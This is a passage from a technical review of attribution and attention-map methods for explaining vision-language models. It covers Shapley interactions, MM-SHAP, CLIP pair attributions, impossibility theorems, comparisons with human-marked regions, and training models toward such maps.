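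| Toy model | v(p) | v(t) | Shapley value of each | Dividend | Drop when the patch is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 | 0 |

In cross-modal synergy, where both the patch and the text are needed, revealing the patch adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of ½. In cross-modal redundancy, where either suffices, the patch adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which also averages ½. When the two are independent hints whose effects add, the patch adds ½ in either order. The same attribution map therefore fits all three cases.

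The Shapley value of the patch equals its effect on its own plus half the dividend, which comes to ½ in all three models (0 + ½, ½ + 0 and 1 − ½). Any other rule that treats the two inputs alike and makes their scores add up to 1 also has to give each of them ½. For example, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input ½ at the point (1, 1) for x₁x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which are smooth versions of the three models.

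Occlusion, which doesn't require its scores to add up, does separate the models, as the last column shows. But it still doesn't distinguish a redundant patch from an irrelevant one.

Shapley values can still show that a model ignores the image. If the text alone gives the answer and the image alone gives nothing, then v(t) = 1 and v(p) = 0, and the patch gets a score of 0. In Agarwal's pneumonia example, a model relied on the word "cough" and ignored the X-ray. Shapley values would expose this shortcut, as long as the researcher computed them for image and text together.

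### What the sign of an interaction means

A positive dividend is fairly easy to interpret, because it means the pair raises the output by more than the sum of the separate effects. A negative one is ambiguous. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes interactions between patches and words, interprets negative values as conflict or redundancy. Suppose the patch and the word each raise the output from 0 to ½ alone but cancel when both are visible. The dividend is then 0 − ½ − ½ + 0 = −1. It is also −1 under redundancy, when either feature alone raises the output to 1 and adding the other changes nothing. The Shapley values distinguish the two cases, because each feature's value is 0 in the conflict and ½ under redundancy. For two features, the dividend, the two Shapley values and v(∅) together determine all four outputs.

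Sources also differ in how they calculate the size of an interaction. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives a worked example with tissue images and gene activity. The model's risk score is 0.4 from the images alone, 0.6 from gene activity alone, and 1.05 from both. The combined score exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.05, but the paper counts only half of this excess as interaction and reports it as about 2.4 percent of the total. Counting all of it would give 4.8 percent. Either convention is valid, but percentages from two studies are comparable only if both used the same one.

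A signed number can also hide two effects that cancel. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues this about the equivalent quantity in information theory, redundancy minus synergy, which can be zero either because both are absent or because they are equally strong. The paper instead uses partial information decomposition, which has four non-negative terms: information that both inputs carry (redundancy), information only in the image, information only in the text, and information that appears only when the two are combined (synergy).

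*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applied partial information decomposition to 20 VLMs on six benchmarks. On MMBench, MMStar and POPE, synergy, the information available only from image and text together, exceeded the information unique to the text. On MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot, text-only information was larger, with a share above 60 percent. POPE and Reefknot both test for hallucination, so benchmarks with similar aims can differ in how much they require the image. These figures describe whole benchmarks and do not show whether a particular answer came from synergy or from text alone.

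### Interactions among hundreds of features

A real input has far more than two features, and a patch and a word may interact only in some contexts. The word "left" may matter to a patch only while the word "dog" is visible too. The Shapley interaction index averages the same four-part difference over every context S that contains neither feature:

Φ(p, t) = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {p, t}) − v(S ∪ {p}) − v(S ∪ {t}) + v(S) ]

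Computing this exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of visible features, and n features have 2ⁿ such sets. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of CLIP with 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens. With each token as a feature, it would need 2²²⁶ outputs, or about 10⁶⁸. Exact Shapley values for single features need the same outputs, so researchers estimate both from samples.

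Listing the results is much easier than computing them. The 226 tokens form 25,425 pairs, which a computer can easily store, although that is a lot for a person to inspect.

### Measuring the share of each modality

Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to measure how much a model relies on text and how much on the image. Earlier studies removed or swapped one input and measured the loss of accuracy. That method fails when a model uses the image but gets the answer wrong, because its accuracy is zero with or without the image. It also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches an image. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will probably reject it with the image blanked out too, so the image appears not to matter.

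MM-SHAP uses the model's output instead of its accuracy. It adds up the absolute Shapley values of the words and of the patches, and reports

text share = Σ|φ| over words / (Σ|φ| over words + Σ|φ| over patches)

An input of 40 tokens has about a trillion possible sets of visible tokens. For an input of n tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 2n + 1 of these sets, or 81 for 40 tokens. They also varied the number of image patches, most often 16, to match the length of the text.

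On captions that correctly described their images in the VALSE benchmark, the average text share was 50.7 percent for CLIP. For two kinds of model that mix image and text through attention, it was 41.9 percent (LXMERT) and 56 to 62 percent (four versions of ALBEF). Earlier papers had reached different conclusions about whether such models favour text or images, and these results suggest that it depends on the model. The score was nearly independent of accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2 percent on a counting test with small numbers to 42.6 percent on a harder one, while its text share only moved from 47.3 to 46.4 percent.

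Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to generative VLMs. They computed Shapley values for every generated token, rescaled them so that each token counted equally, and averaged them. In four 7-billion-parameter models, the text share was 85 to 97 percent when the models answered questions from a standard dataset, and 1 to 30 percentage points lower when they explained their answers.

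All three toy models have a text share of 50 percent, so CLIP's balanced score doesn't show how it combines image and text. A high text share doesn't prove a language prior either. Suppose a model needs one image patch and all nine words of a question to produce the answer. Each of the ten gets a Shapley value of 0.1, so the text share is 90 percent, even though the model can't produce the answer without the patch. Generative models may score high on text partly because they can't answer a question whose words are missing.

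Sampling may add a bias because MM-SHAP takes absolute values before averaging. A patch with a true score of zero will usually get a small positive contribution from noise. With similar numbers of patches and words, this would push the text share towards 50 percent. Parcalabescu and Frank say that the number of samples has very little effect on averages over a dataset because errors cancel, but only errors in signed scores cancel this way.

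### Interactions inside CLIP's score

CLIP is a natural place to look for interactions because it multiplies an image vector by a text vector. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the dividend, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two players:

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

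Here a is the image, b is the caption, r_a is a black image and r_b is a row of padding tokens. The expression equals a double integral of gradients, taken along the line from the black image to the real one and the line from the padding to the real caption. Since CLIP encodes image and text separately, the double integral splits into two single integrals, each much like integrated gradients. Multiplying their results gives a score for every pair of image patch and word.

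Apart from rounding in the integrals, the pair scores add up to the dividend. They add up to CLIP's score only if the three terms with a black image or a padding caption are close to zero. Users can check this by running CLIP on those pairs.

Moeller and colleagues tested whether the highest-scored patch for an object's name fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object. For OpenAI's CLIP on COCO photographs, it did in 79 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the next best method. The same method reached only 63 percent on a CLIP model trained on other data, so the result depends on both the model and the method. They also removed patches, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's score, where lower is better. The area was 16.3 for their method and 20.5 for a random order. Four alternatives ranged from 20.3 to 24.0, so none was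 a real improvement on random order.

The pair scores showed that a mismatch between a name and an object often lowers CLIP's score for the caption, which a map of single scores would have hidden. In photographs with two objects, the score between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1 percent of cases, while the score between a name and the other object was negative in 65.6 percent. When a plausible wrong object replaced the correct one in a caption, CLIP's score fell in 89.1 percent of cases in one dataset, but the pair score for that object fell in only 74.1 percent. In at least 15 percent of cases, then, the method attributed the drop to something other than the replaced object.

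They do not claim their scores are guaranteed to be faithful. To save time, they stopped the calculation at the second-to-last layer of each encoder, after most of the mixing between tokens.

FIxLIP, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, masks parts of the image and caption and fits a formula to the results:

v(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

M is the set of visible tokens. The first sum covers each token in M, and the second covers every pair, including pairs within the image or within the caption. For two features, the formula is exact and the pair term is the dividend.

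The fit uses weighted Banzhaf interactions, a relative of the Shapley index. Shapley's formula gives every size of context the same total weight, including contexts with almost everything hidden and the picture unrecognisable. Banzhaf weights treat each token as visible with a fixed probability r, and setting r to 0.7 favours inputs that look more like normal ones.

Baniecki and colleagues also give a rule for turning pair scores back into an ordinary map. A token's score is its own term plus r times the sum of its pair terms. With r = 0.5, the patch gets ½ in all three toy models. With r = 0.7, it gets 0.7 when both inputs are needed, 0.5 when they are additive and 0.3 when either suffices, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

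The sampling is practical because CLIP encodes images and text separately. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions take 2,000 encodings and give a million similarity scores. This made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. In a generative VLM, each of the million combinations would need its own run. Ky and colleagues left FIxLIP out of their benchmark of such models because of the computation it requires. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to another dual encoder.

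In their main comparison with single-score methods, Baniecki and colleagues combined four images into one and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects in it. They counted a positive interaction as correct if it linked a word to the object it named, and a negative interaction as correct if it linked a word to anything else. Shapley values scored 0.70 when the caption named one object and 0.37 when it named four, while FIxLIP with r = 0.7 scored 0.83 and 0.85.

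Much of that gap comes from the task, because a single score per patch cannot record which word the patch goes with. The scoring rule also assumes that CLIP treats every mismatch as negative evidence, but Moeller and colleagues found this in only about two thirds of cases. So a method could lose points for correctly reporting a positive interaction in CLIP.

In one example, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" to a patch showing the word "dollar". CLIP had matched the caption partly by reading text in the image, and an ordinary attribution map would not have shown which word the patch supported.

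Pair scores also can't always distinguish a three-way interaction from separate pairwise ones. If an output needs three features at once, the Shapley interaction index gives ½ to each of the three pairs. It gives the same scores if each pair independently adds ½. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that FIxLIP doesn't model interactions among more than two features. Its fit also became less accurate as the number of tokens grew.

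### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Interactions are not the only thing that scores can hide. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies even to a model with one feature. It concerns methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline.
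- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide between two claims about how the output responds when a feature changes slightly, for instance that it rises or that it falls. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of deciding correctly under each claim, for the least favourable model that fits it. The theorem states that

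specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip that ignores the score achieves equality, so no rule for reading the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

For example, suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models, but increasing x slightly raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The general proof constructs a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score by changing the model's outputs away from the input.

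The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, with some of the baseline lying outside the small region in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain these bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to features with enough discrete values.

Attribution might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They used the attribution scores to predict whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a standard way to estimate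 Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. These tests varied single pixels in small classifiers, which is quite different from varying patches in a VLM.

Several things remain possible. All the methods work for linear models. A plain gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. One can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with probability of at least

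1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to find a single feature's effect about 92 percent of the time. For ten features that may act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 queries to succeed just over 90 percent of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, much like the computation needed for exact Shapley values.

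The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients satisfies both properties in the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values are unfaithful in every sense. A Shapley value is a correct average of a feature's effect over the different orders in which features can be revealed, and the mistake is to use it to predict something else. The theorem is about small changes to the input, so it doesn't directly address what VLM users most often ask, which is whether the answer would stay the same if a whole patch were covered. The toy models do address this, because the patch has a score of ½ in all of them, but covering it lowers the output by 1, ½ or 0, depending on the model.

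*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions with a single group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In the toy model where both inputs are needed, this would give the whole score of 1 to the patch and the word together.

### Testing Agarwal's requirement

Agarwal argues that an explanation of a multimodal model should change when removing a modality changes the output. For a modality m, such as the image, let Δfₘ be the change in output when a neutral input replaces it, and ΔEₘ the change in that modality's explanation. The requirement is that, for all inputs,

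ΔEₘ ≥ αₘ Δfₘ − βₘ

for some constants αₘ > 0 and βₘ ≥ 0. If the answer collapses without the image, the image's explanation should change substantially as well.

As written, the inequality is too easy to satisfy. If the output is a probability, Δfₘ is at most 1. With both constants set to 1, the right side is then never above zero, and a method that draws the same map for every input passes. Even with βₘ set to zero, an edge detector passes if αₘ is small enough. It doesn't use the model at all, but its map always changes when a blank image replaces the photograph, because it draws lines only on the photograph. A usable test would need constants fixed in advance, on a scale that makes different methods comparable.

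The inequality also sets no upper limit on how much an explanation can change. Agarwal says it prevents an explanation from overstating a modality's role, and that the explanation should barely change if the output barely changes, but the formula doesn't enforce this. In the toy model where either input suffices, the inequality allows the patch's Shapley value to fall from ½ to 0 when the patch is hidden, even though the output stays at 1. An upper limit would rule out such cases, but it would also reject any explanation that gives credit to redundant evidence. Whether it should reject those explanations depends on whether "used" means that the evidence contributed or that the model needed it.

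Agarwal's abstract describes a different, more promising test, which removes one modality and measures the change in the other modality's explanation. Removing the word lowers the patch's Shapley value from ½ to 0 when the model needs both inputs, leaves it at ½ when the model is additive, and raises it to 1 when either input suffices. The change is always half the size of the dividend, so the test measures interaction directly. However, it would not work as a pass-or-fail test of explanations. In the additive model, removing the word lowers the output by ½ but should leave the patch's score unchanged, so a correct explanation would fail with βₘ = 0.

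Agarwal adds two further criteria, one of which is stability: small changes to an input should cause only small changes in the explanation. In one example, slightly changing a photograph did not alter a model's caption about a white dog, but it moved the concept "memes" above "puppy" in the explanation. The stability criterion also depends on constants that Agarwal does not specify.

The other tests whether the highlighted parts of a modality are sufficient and necessary. Keeping only those parts should preserve the output, and removing them should change it. The other modality stays intact in both cases. When either the patch or the word is enough to produce the output, removing only the patch changes nothing, so a map that correctly credits the patch fails the removal test. Removing both would lower the output from 1 to 0, and Ky and colleagues include such joint removals in their Synergistic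 Faithfulness metric.

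## Comparing maps with human-marked regions and with correct answers

The simplest way to check an attribution map is to compare it with something people already know, such as which part of the image is relevant to the question or whether the model answered correctly. Neither comparison requires changing the input or the model. However, a person decides which part of the image is relevant, so a map that matches that part is plausible but may still be unfaithful.

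### Where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, had online workers mark the relevant parts of photographs for about 60,000 questions. Each worker saw a blurred photograph, a question and the correct answer, and used the mouse to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer. In a pilot, a second group of people answered 78.7 percent of questions correctly from the partly sharpened images and 80.0 percent from the original photographs, so the marked regions contained almost everything a person needed to answer.

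Das and colleagues compared these human maps with the attention maps of two question-answering models of the time. They shrank every map to a 14-by-14 grid, ranked the cells and computed the rank correlation. The better model's maps had a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while different people's maps had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. A program that predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no question to answer had a correlation of 0.50 with the human maps.

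That program did well largely because it favours the centre of the image. People tend to ask about objects there, and a plain blob in the centre had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. When Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best attention map's to 0.11. An overlap score is hard to interpret without a baseline like the blob.

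They concluded that the models did not seem to use the same regions as people. This follows only if the attention maps are faithful. If they aren't, the models may have used the marked regions. A high correlation between the maps and the marked regions would be just as ambiguous.

The regions that people mark also aren't the only ones that could support an answer. People who were asked which game was being played sharpened the player and the racket. If a model recognises tennis from the lines on the court, a faithful map highlights the lines and gets a low score when compared with the human-marked regions. Das and colleagues similarly noted that people could probably still answer after someone blacked out random pixels, so it is unclear what the smallest necessary region would be.

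*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) made a similar comparison for 26 recent VLMs, using 31,433 marked regions in 1,000 images. The regions cover concepts from colours and textures to objects and actions. For each image, every model received the same caption, and the study compared the attention from each concept's word with that concept's region. In the best model, the point with the most attention fell inside the region 38.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for random maps.

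They take this as evidence that VLMs often rely on the wrong parts of an image. However, they chose attention over Grad-CAM and another method because it matched the marked regions best, so they chose the most plausible map. The regions may also favour attention. Where existing datasets had no annotation for a concept, several tools proposed a region, one of them by combining VLMs' attention maps. That tool's proposals were most useful for concepts such as colours and edges. More than half of the regions came from existing datasets, so the effect on the overall scores is probably small.

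### Training a model towards human-marked regions

If low overlap means that a model uses the wrong evidence, training it to use the human-marked regions should improve its answers. HINT, a 2019 training method, was an attempt to do this with human maps like those of Das and colleagues. It uses gradients to measure how sensitive the correct answer is to each region, and penalises the model when ranking the regions by sensitivity gives a different order from the human ranking. A related method, SCR, penalises the model when an unimportant region has more influence on the correct answer than an important one.

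Both methods raised accuracy substantially on VQA-CPv2, a dataset designed to expose language priors. The usual answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets, so a model that has memorised the usual training answers does badly on the test set.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In two others they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly:

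| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human-marked | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted human scores | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training with the wrong regions raised accuracy as much as training with the right ones. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the whole gain to the extra penalty, which stopped the models from fitting the training answers so closely. HINT with human regions lowered accuracy on the training set from 84.0 to 73.9 percent. On another dataset, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, it lowered test accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. They also tried a penalty that used no regions and pushed the model's score for every answer towards zero. With this penalty applied to 1 percent of the training data, the model reached 48.9 percent accuracy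 on VQA-CPv2.

Using human-marked regions made the maps somewhat more plausible. For about 30 percent of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones, a higher share than with inverted or random scores. However, accuracy was no higher than with inverted or random scores.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) defends this kind of training. The models in these experiments received features from image regions, and those features often failed to represent the object the question was about. If a racket is missing from the input, a model can't learn to rely on it. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when training and testing take this into account. The result from Shrestha and colleagues may therefore apply only to the usual conditions, but their control is still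 necessary. Unless training on the wrong regions gives a smaller gain in accuracy, the gain isn't evidence that a model learned to use the marked regions.

### Rewarding a model for its maps

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, applied the same idea to Qwen2.5-VL, which they trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They needed a map that was cheap enough to compute during training, so they used quantities that the model calculates anyway. When an attention head draws on a patch, it multiplies the patch's attention weight by a vector called the value, which holds the information that the head takes from the patch. The map adds up how much these products raise the logit of the generated word:

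score of patch p = max(0, Σ aₚ × (vₚ · w))

where the sum runs over all heads and layers, aₚ is the attention weight on the patch, vₚ is its value, and w is the direction that raises the word's logit.

This counts only what goes directly from a patch to the word. It leaves out information that first passes through other tokens and the steps that process each token individually. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient or masking methods may be more faithful, but cite earlier findings that indirect contributions are minor. To explain an answer that follows written reasoning, they multiply the attention from reasoning to image by the attention from answer to reasoning. This map covers only image information that reached the answer through the reasoning.

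The training data consisted of 8,080 questions with a human-drawn box around the relevant part of each image. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training favoured those with a higher reward than the others. The reward was the sum of three parts: whether the answer was correct, whether the response had the right format, and

map reward = total score inside the box / total score over the whole image

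In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average share inside the box rose from 19.3 to 30.1 percent, and the proportion of cases in which the highest-scored point fell inside the box rose from 24.5 to 38.6 percent. A comparison model trained without the map reward reached 25.3 and 32.6 percent, so more than half of each increase may have come from the rest of the training. On nine benchmarks, the map reward raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points over the comparison model. Training on the map reward alone gave accuracy 0.6 points lower than training on the full reward.

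Gong and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-scored pixels first. They measured how likely the model was to still produce its original response, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full one. On photographs from the COCO collection, removing the top 5 percent of pixels lowered the likelihood to 71.0 with their map and 76.4 with AttnLRP, the next best. The insertion results were less clear. With 15 percent of pixels restored to a blank image, the likelihood was 14.4 for their map and 23.5 for Token Activation Map. With 30 percent restored, these two methods and AttnLRP were all close to 45.

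These tests support the map reasonably well for the model they used, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained without the map reward. They don't show that the map stays faithful after a model is trained with that reward. Training can raise the reward by making the model rely more on the region in the box, but it can also do so by changing the route information takes to the answer. Suppose the patches in the box add 1 directly to the answer's logit and the background adds 3, so the box has 25 percent of the total. If the model learns to send two thirds of the background's information through a word in the question, the background's direct contribution falls to 1. The box now has 50 percent, although the answer depends on the same pixels as before.

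There is no sign that this happened in Saliency-R1, but the overlap score could not reveal it. A map with a single bright patch inside the box gets the full reward, so a model can score high without using the whole region. After training that rewards overlap with the boxes, high overlap mainly shows that the training worked. Independent evidence would have to come from a method that was not used in the reward, such as covering the boxed region in the photograph and asking the trained model again.

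Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, went further and gave no reward for correct answers. They rewarded only the format and the attention on the target region, measured at the words where the model was least certain. The average score of Qwen3-VL-8B on nine benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 65.7. Attention on the right region probably contributed to this gain, but neither team's main experiments include the control that undermined HINT, which is training with boxes in the wrong places. If that gave similar gains, something else about the training would have to explain them.

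### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

Attention maps sometimes highlight the right region even when the answer is wrong. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about images in which people had marked the evidence, often a piece of text. In each model family they examined, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong.

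They also measured how well attention separates the evidence from everything else, using the chance that a random patch from the evidence has more attention than a random patch from elsewhere. Across six models, this chance was 66 to 80 percent when they averaged the later half of the layers and 51 to 73 percent when they averaged the earlier half. It rose to between 79 and 85 percent when they chose the best tenth of the layers for each model and cleaned up the resulting map.

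Liu and colleagues then used these maps to darken the parts of the image that got little attention, and asked the models the same questions again. Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Telling the models to pay attention to the visual evidence changed that share by less than one point.

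For four of the eight models, the maps came from Qwen2.5-VL because of a technical problem with extracting attention, so their gains don't show that these models had found the evidence themselves. But the other four gained 5.5 points on average, so the result doesn't depend on the maps from Qwen2.5-VL.

The improvement after darkening the background shows that the models' attention was on a useful region. It is less clear that the models had "seen" the evidence on the first attempt. They might have failed to extract the text from that region, and darkening removes distractions and may make the text easier to read.

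The total amount of attention on the image is an even weaker guide. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said a cricket bat was under a batter's body. Attention on the image peaked in the layer that produced the wrong answer. For a set of similar errors, they converted the internal state at different layers into an answer. The layer with the most attention on the image gave the right answer in only 7.7 percent of cases.

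Cao and colleagues propose looking at how sharply attention varies between neighbouring patches. The layer where it varied least gave the right answer in 43 percent of the same cases. Random guessing would have been right in about half of them, because the benchmark's questions have yes-or-no answers, but Cao and colleagues interpret the result as the correct answer briefly resurfacing.

### The same map with different values

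An attention map shows the weight that an attention head gives each patch, but not the value that the head multiplies by that weight. Suppose positive values support the answer "lesion" and negative values support "no lesion". A patch with a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.8 towards "lesion" if its value is 1 and 0.8 against it if its value is −1, but the attention map is identical in both cases.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, collected pairs of medical scans of the same patient, one plain and one with a contrast agent, a substance that makes some tissues stand out. The scans in each pair were aligned so that the same patch showed the same anatomy. They selected questions about liver scans that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the contrast scan.

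The model's attention maps for the two scans were similar, but not identical, despite the opposite results. When Zhao and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on the two kinds of scan, the maps had an average similarity of 0.65, where 1 means the patterns match exactly.

To find out what made the difference, they copied either the attention weights or the values from one scan's run into the other's, and left the other quantity alone. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

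| Model | Copied quantity | From enhanced to plain | From plain to enhanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | Attention weights | +22.4 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | Values | +37.6 | −24.9 |
| MedGemma | Attention weights | +34.8 | −12.3 |
| MedGemma | Values | +57.8 | −32.1 |

Copying the values had a larger effect than copying the attention weights in both models and both directions. They also copied the enhanced scan's values into Qwen3-VL's run on the plain scan, then added noise to its attention weights. Even at the higher of two noise levels, accuracy was 32.1 points above where it started, a larger gain than from copying the enhanced scan's attention weights without noise.

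The attention weights still matter, since copying them alone corrected between a fifth and a third of the answers. The selection of questions also exaggerates the changes. Every answer was initially wrong from the plain scan and right from the enhanced scan, so accuracy could only rise on the first and fall on the second. The correct answer must often have been nearly as probable as the wrong one, because copying the values into Qwen3-VL's run on the plain scan corrected more than a third of the answers while raising the average probability of the correct answer by only 5.5 percentage points.

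The map in Saliency-R1 includes the values, so this criticism applies to it less than to a map of raw attention. Liu and colleagues used attention weights alone and found that models attend to the right place even when they answer wrongly, as one would expect if the values there are sometimes uninformative.

### When attention does predict correct answers

Several studies from 2026 nevertheless found that models do better when more of their attention goes to the right place. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested this with visual puzzles, such as working out how a folded sheet of paper would look when opened. For 200 multiple-choice puzzles, they measured how much attention went to the correct option while the model wrote its reasoning. This attention had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly, which rose to 0.41 after they corrected for patches that attract attention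 whatever their content.

When the model was right, the correct option got an average score of 0.24 and the wrong options 0.16. When it was wrong, the averages were 0.18 and 0.17, a difference that could easily be chance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can find the relevant information but fail to reason about it. That conclusion doesn't fit the second pair of scores well, because they show no clear preference for the correct option. In Liu and colleagues' results, by contrast, attention favoured the evidence even when the model answered wrongly. One reason for the difference may be that text in a document can stand out before the model has worked out an answer, whereas the correct option in a puzzle doesn't stand out until the model has solved it.

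Other studies compared whole models. Across 16 VLMs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the overlap of attention with marked regions and the average score on three tests for hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't there. Ou and colleagues also found that models with more final-layer attention on the target object tended to answer more questions correctly. Neither comparison can separate the effect of attention from that of other differences between the models, such as the quality of their training data or vision encoders.

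Ou and colleagues therefore tried reducing the attention directly. They took 100 questions and scaled down Qwen3-VL-8B's attention on the relevant region:

| Attention kept on the region | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 14 |
| 50 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 10 |
| None | 3 |

The final drop is large relative to the starting point, but the model initially answered only 14 questions correctly, and the smaller drops amount to three or four questions. Without a comparison that removes attention from an irrelevant region of the same size, some of the loss could come from general disruption. The result is also compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings. When the attention weight is zero, a head can't pass on any of a patch's value, so this experiment removes both the attention and the information it would have carried.

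A correlation between attention and accuracy can coexist with many wrong answers that have the evidence in view. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention on the evidence | 60 | 20 |
| Attention elsewhere | 5 | 15 |

The model answers 75 percent of questions correctly when its attention is on the evidence and 25 percent when it isn't, a correlation of 0.42 between attention and correctness. But its attention is also on the evidence for 20 of the 35 wrong answers. Looking only at the errors would therefore show that the model usually attends to the right place when it fails, even though attention predicts success across all 100 questions.

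The studies also hold different things constant. Zhao and colleagues compared two scans of the same anatomy with the same question, so attention should change little between them. Attention varies much more across different questions, and some of that variation reflects how difficult the questions are. A large, clear object receives more attention and is also easier to identify, so attention and accuracy would rise together even if neither caused the other.

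The studies also measure attention in different layers. Ou and colleagues used the final layer. Chen and colleagues found that overlap with the marked regions was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the end, and Liu and colleagues selected the layers with the best overlap for each model. A model that scores low in the final layer may therefore score high a few layers earlier.

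None of these correlations establishes that an attention map is faithful, because an explanation should work as well for a model's mistakes as for its correct answers, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. A method that always highlighted the object named in the question would contain no information about the model, but its maps would overlap well with human regions and might predict accuracy if questions about large objects are easier.

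### Whether heatmaps help people judge answers

A map that predicts correctness imperfectly could still help someone decide which answers to trust. In the example of 100 questions, a person who accepts every answer makes the right decision 65 times. A person who accepts only answers with attention on the evidence makes the right decision 75 times, but still accepts 20 of the 35 wrong answers. This person also has to know where the evidence is, which is hard in a medical scan. The maps would help little with pairs like those of Zhao and colleagues, where right and wrong answers come with similar maps.

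Selvaraju and colleagues ran two controlled trials of heatmaps in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, both with image classifiers. In one, 43 online workers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and were asked which object it explained. They were right 44 percent of the time with an older gradient method and 61 percent of the time when that method was combined with Grad-CAM. This shows that people could tell from the combined map which class it was for, which they can't do with attention rollout.

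In the other trial, 54 workers compared maps from two classifiers, one of which was more accurate, and rated which seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, the more accurate classifier got an average rating of 1.00 with the older method and 1.27 with the Grad-CAM version. Both classifiers had identified the object correctly in every image, so the workers favoured the more accurate one based on its maps alone. Judging this way would mislead them about any model whose maps make it seem more reliable than it is.

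## Removing and restoring parts of the input

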